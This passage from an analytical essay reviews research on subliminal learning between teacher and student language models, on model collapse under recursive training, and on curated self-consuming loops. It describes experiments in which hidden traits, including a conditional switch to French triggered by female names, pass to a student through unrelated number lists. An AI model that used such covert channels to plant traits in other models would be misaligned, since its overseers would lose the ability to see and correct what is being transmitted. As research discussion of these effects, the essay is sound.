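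The usual explanation depends on the student starting with nearly the same weights as the teacher. Whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes its probabilities for numbers. When the student learns to match those numbers, the easiest adjustment is one that also makes it favour cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) emphasises that the numbers are informative only because the two models share the same accidental connections, and that they mean nothing in themselves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student mostly learns a single direction to add to its internal states, which would explain why only some traits transfer.

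Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that part of the signal is simply how often a biased teacher uses each number. They built new lists with the same frequencies but in random order. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, where the order and context of the numbers must matter more.

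Transfer is fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a trained Qwen model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. They found that transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small Pythia model after training all its weights.

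Traits pass much more readily from teacher to student when the two models share a starting point, but this isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the student favoured the chosen animal more than every control student did. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits also passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

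Skills can transfer too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to spelling. Training a student on the written answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. When the original model wrote the answers instead, the student scored 26.6%. A student from a different model family did not improve.

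The student could already count letters, though weakly. To test a new skill, Dubiński and colleagues taught the teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They then trained students on text from the teacher that was unrelated to the task. When a student was trained on the teacher's 32 highest token probabilities at each position, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A simple linear formula fitted to the network's real outputs explained 27%. When a student was trained only on the sampled words, its predictions explained none of the variation, although it did learn to answer with four numbers.

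A third experiment gives a rough estimate of how much is lost by training on samples alone instead of token probabilities. The teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and it then wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on the token probabilities for 90,000 lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when they saw such a name. A student trained on samples alone, from 4.5 million lists, peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

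Taken literally, premise 3 is therefore false even for samples. But none of these experiments tested whether a student could learn a fact such as the area of a lake, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. A single direction in a model's internal states can represent a liking for cats, and that liking affects the model's answers to many prompts. A model holds a vast number of facts, and any one of them would probably affect unrelated text too little for a student to learn it. The experiment with the random network is the closest test of detailed new information, which passed through probabilities but not through samples.

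Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student start from the same base model, but then the student already has the facts that the teacher learned in pretraining. When the student is built from a different base model and may lack those facts, the effect is usually weak or absent.

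## What happens over several generations of models

Premise 4 is that nothing else in the student's training supplies what the teacher's outputs leave out. This matters more when students become teachers, because small losses at each step could add up.

An answer can disappear over several generations because a finite sample misses it by chance, or because each round of training selects against it when raters prefer something else. Only selection by raters involves approval, and original data protects against chance loss and selection to different degrees.

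### Losing answers by chance

Suppose a model recommends the four sea novels in their original shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and no raters are involved. A developer draws 1,000 recommendations and trains a student that reproduces their proportions exactly, then draws 1,000 from the student to train the next model, and so on. *The Sea-Wolf* should appear about 50 times in the first set, but it could easily appear 43 or 57 times, and the student would reproduce that share. The book's share therefore changes at random from one generation to the next. If it reaches zero, it stays there, because the title no longer appears in the training data.

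*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a process like this always ends with a single answer. Each answer's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so *The Sea-Wolf* has a 5% chance of outlasting the other three books and a 95% chance of eventually disappearing. Across many such chains, each book's average share stays at its original level, so chance removes variety without favouring typical answers.

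The rarest answers are the most likely to disappear. If an answer should appear once in a dataset on average, there is about a 37% chance that it does not appear at all.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. For every 64-token block of the training set, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, and the researchers trained the next model on this output. They repeated this for nine generations. When models trained on no original text after the first round, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, it rose only slightly.

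Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, the models' outputs narrowed, as more of their text was of a kind to which the first model assigned high probability. The models also accumulated new errors, and a growing share of their text was of a kind that the first model would almost never have written.

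OPT-125m had no preference training, so this well-known result doesn't show how training for approval affects outputs. Some of the loss probably came from the way the researchers generated text, not from chance alone. They used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step and returns the most probable one. This favours typical text in every generation, much as a low temperature does.

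### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

In the main version of that experiment, each model's outputs replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the outputs to the earlier data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including TinyStories.

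When new stories replaced old ones, error on held-out original stories rose with every generation, and it rose faster when the models wrote at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. Adding stories also gave the models more training data, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with a synthetic set that grew each generation. Error still rose, though more slowly.

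A simple mathematical model explains the difference. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship to the previous one's noisy predictions. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of squared error, so after ten generations the error is ten times that of the first model. If data accumulate, the noise from generation i affects only 1/i of the data, so it adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model.

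When data accumulates across generations, each model needs more computing because it trains on more data than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) let the data accumulate but trained each model on a random sample of it, fixed in size. In five settings, including fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, error rose higher than with full accumulation but then usually levelled off.

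Another experiment varied the amounts of original and synthetic data separately. With about a thousand original examples or fewer, adding a little synthetic data improved Gemma's predictions of real text. With plenty of original examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the predictions worse, and in some cases removing all the synthetic data improved them more than doubling the original data did.

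*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues from results like these that the popular fear of useless future models rests on unrealistic experiments. It notes that existing online data remains available after a model is trained, and that the large developers have already collected human text from before chatbots. It also found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, which lead researchers to disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In one study of image models, error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. This is collapse if any increase in error counts, but not if error has to grow without limit.

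Their objection is persuasive for the public web, and it refutes premise 4 wherever a developer still has the original text. It is weaker where the original text is gone, as in Gwern's examples, because the experiments with replacement are the realistic ones there.

### Average error and rare knowledge

These reassuring results concern average error, which can barely change when a model loses rare knowledge. If one token in a million states some obscure fact, and a model's probability for that token falls a thousandfold, the average loss rises by only about 0.000007. In the experiments by Kazdan and colleagues on mixtures of original and synthetic data, losses ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4, so a change that small would be invisible on a graph.

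In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments, rare features disappeared even though data accumulated. They trained a series of image models on photographs of faces. With replacement, the models eventually produced essentially one face. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Error also rose slowly in this experiment, unlike in the one with stories.

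Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish average error from error on rare cases. They forecast that "Real tail data and modes will be lost", but they do not know how much or how fast. They knew of no work that connected the loss of rare data to whether data accumulate.

They do calculate how long the chance process described above would take. The expected number of generations before only one answer remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. For the four novels and 1,000 samples, that is on the order of a thousand generations. For all the text on the internet, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing. But this is the time until only one answer remains, and a fact that appears once in a training set could be missing from the next.

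Accumulation protects such a fact as long as developers train on all the accumulated text. If they train on a fixed amount of it, the protection weakens as the total grows. Suppose each generation adds as much text as the original. After nine generations, the original text is a tenth of the total. Even if no model ever mentioned *The Sea-Wolf* again, a sample of 1,000 recommendations would still contain it about five times. After 99 generations, it would appear about once in every two samples.

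### Selection in every generation

By chance alone, a rare answer's share is as likely to rise as to fall, so the answer may recover. But selection for approval shifts that share in the same direction every generation, even without RLHF.

Users of the image generator Midjourney see four pictures per request and choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of these enlarged pictures, so anyone who trains on it trains on approved outputs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when developers repeat this over successive generations of models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

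In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the user's reward for it. The next model learns to reproduce the chosen outputs. When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds, the probability is proportional to

p₀(y) × e^(t·r(y)).

This is the RLHF optimum with β = 1/t, so ten rounds of choosing and retraining have the same effect as one complete round of RLHF at β = 0.1. Nobody writes down the reward, and the new model trains only on the chosen outputs.

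Giving users fewer outputs to choose from slows this down. When they choose among K outputs, one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K. Users who choose among four pictures, for example, can make a kind of picture at most four times as common in each generation.

If the process runs for long enough on curated outputs alone, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to one another. Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds.

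A second reward was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the class proportions still became unequal because the classifier recognises some classes more easily than others. Typicality bias could have a similar effect on text. When original photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose.

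These experiments used images and artificial data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to users whose tastes change with what the model shows them, and includes tests on news text with GPT-2. It lists loss of diversity as one of the risks and finds that original data has a stabilising effect. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when someone deliberately chose outputs to mislead it.

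### Two rounds of approval

The four sea novels show how much original data can and cannot do. In the earlier example, one round of approval optimisation with typicality bias raised each book's share to the power 4 and rescaled the shares. Suppose a new model learns the resulting proportions exactly and then goes through the same kind of tuning. In one version, it trains only on the first model's outputs. In the other, 20% of its training data is original:

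| Novel | Original share | After first tuning | After second tuning, outputs only | Before second tuning, 20% original data | After second tuning, 20% original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moby-Dick* | 50% | 87.9% | 99.97% | 80.3% | 99.87% |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 30% | 11.4% | 0.03% | 15.1% | 0.13% |
| *Lord Jim* | 15% | 0.7% | 1 in 230 million | 3.6% | 1 in 260,000 |
| *The Sea-Wolf* | 5% | 0.009% | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1.0% | 1 in 40 million |

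*Moby-Dick* starts out ten times as common as *The Sea-Wolf*. Each round of tuning raises that ratio to the fourth power, so *Moby-Dick* is 10⁴ times as common after the first round and 10¹⁶ times as common after the second. After the second round, *The Sea-Wolf* would not appear in any dataset that anyone could collect.

With 20% original data, the book's share before the second tuning is at least 20% of 5%, or 1%, however narrow the first model was. That is more than a hundred times its share of the first model's outputs, and enough for the new model to learn about the book. The same minimum applies in every later generation, and any fixed share of original data sets a minimum for each answer in this way. Ferbach and colleagues prove a stronger result, that the whole distribution stays close to the original, but only when original data makes up more than half of the total, or more than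 three quarters if users choose among four outputs.

Yet after the second tuning, only one in 40 million recommendations is for *The Sea-Wolf*, far fewer than after the first. In later generations, the rate would settle at about one in 66 million. Original data keeps the same knowledge available for each new model to learn, but the model's default answers remain extremely narrow. To get the book mentioned again, a developer would have to change the tuning or ask about the book directly.

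These numbers depend on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that what raters find familiar shifts to match the newer model. If their tastes stayed fixed, the second round would repeat the first round's reward, and *Moby-Dick* would end up 10⁷ times as common as *The Sea-Wolf* instead of 10¹⁶. The second is the power of 4, which nobody has measured well. At the lower estimate of 1.06, two rounds would leave *Moby-Dick* only about 13 times as common.

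### Which kinds of text lose most

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) asked whether model outputs degrade less over generations with some kinds of human training text than with others. They fine-tuned small base models on Twitter posts, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, they added the model's outputs and new human text to a shared pool, then fine-tuned a fresh base model on a sample of that pool. They repeated this for 20 generations.

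On a large collection of tweets, quality and diversity barely changed when models wrote one sixteenth of each new batch. Both fell when models wrote an eighth, fell further at a quarter, and stopped falling beyond a half. Other datasets behaved differently. On Wikipedia, for example, the largest drops came at intermediate shares.

To find out why, the researchers divided four of the datasets into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each. Clusters with more varied wording lost more quality and diversity, while clusters of higher-quality text lost less of both. Clusters with a wider range of meanings lost less quality. Those whose texts gathered around a single centre, as in a bell curve, lost more. These are correlations, but the ones for wording were fairly consistent across the datasets.

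In another test, the models trained on all three sources together. Only three of the 21 significant effects crossed from one source to another. Keeping Wikipedia varied and well written would therefore do little for what a model writes in the style of a forum, and models could lose knowledge that people share mainly on forums even while their encyclopedic text does not deteriorate.

Kovač and colleagues also used tweets by US senators. Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common, strongly left-wing and right-wing ones became rarer, and mildly partisan ones kept about the same share. The models were base models and no rater had approved or rejected anything, so imitation alone can make extreme opinions rarer. However, the language model that judged each tweet's politics had been through post-training, which may have affected what it classed as neutral.

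### Losing facts while the text stays fluent

Those measures don't show whether statements are true. To test factual accuracy, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-trained model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own continuations. After each generation, they asked it 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography, history and world religions.

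A model trained only on synthetic text declined in three stages. At first, its answers were mostly as good as before. Its accuracy then fell, while its answers remained well-formed and confident. Finally, the answers were no longer well-formed either. When half or a quarter of the training text was synthetic, the model reached the second stage later and did not reach the third.

The middle stage is the worrying one for developers, because a filter that checks for fluent text would let the errors through to the next model. In the paper's example, the model trained on text that is half synthetic at first answers a question about ancient India correctly, with a probability of about 95%. By the eleventh generation, it gives a wrong answer with a probability of 98%. But the original model also got this question wrong, so the example shows that answers change between generations more than it shows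 a gradual loss of knowledge.

Choosing training text by subject slowed the decline. When the text was about world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general text. Over 14 generations, those rates add up to losses of less than one point and nearly 12 points.

The study has no chain of models trained only on real text, so some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting from repeated fine-tuning. But the decline was faster with more synthetic text, which suggests that forgetting is not the whole explanation. The main text and the appendix define the synthetic share in opposite ways, and the complete breakdown at "100%" fits only the main text's definition. Because the study used one small model and five subjects, its results are more useful as a warning about how to measure collapse than as a guide to how fast it happens in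 larger models.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measured the range of claims that released models make and found that it has generally increased over time, even though newer models have presumably trained on more model-written text. That counts against a rapid loss of diversity from one generation to the next. However, every system in the study still gave a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, likewise found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

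Letting a model look up documents before answering significantly widened its range of claims. If a developer trains a later model on those answers, the answers can pass on facts from the documents, as rewritten web pages do. The documents are then part of the "something else" that premise 4 rules out. Looking up documents does not fill every gap, because on topics specific to one country, the models' knowledge matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language.

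### Model-written text on the open web

Developers choose how much synthetic text to add, but they have less control over how much is already in a web crawl. Visokay and colleagues estimate that models wrote or edited text on about 24% of crawlable pages, which is close to the share at which Kovač and colleagues saw clear losses on tweets. The share among newly written pages is probably higher, since most older pages predate chatbots.

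The comparison is loose. A page counts towards the 24% even if a person wrote most of it and a model only tidied the grammar. Kovač and colleagues' models wrote whole posts that nobody checked, whereas people often discard or correct bad outputs before publishing. This keeps some errors out of the next training set, but it is also the kind of selection that Ferbach and colleagues describe. If developers' filters favour the best-connected sites, Visokay and colleagues' lower estimate for those sites may be closer to what developers train on.

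Gwern claims that models with no preference training of their own already pick up ChatGPT's habits from chatbot-written text. They almost certainly could. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all of TinyStories, the "original" data in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment. The small models trained on it had no preference training, but they wrote the same sort of tidy children's story, one of which ended with everyone living happily ever after. So as the experiment accumulated data, it preserved text that chatbots had written.

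Those models were trained only on TinyStories, though, while a web crawl is mostly human writing. Developers now also deliberately add synthetic text to pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell whether a recent base model that sounds like ChatGPT learned to do so from that text or from the web. Either way, the effect has not yet made base models as narrow as chatbots, since Olmo 3's base model still wrote far more varied stories than the finished models built on it.
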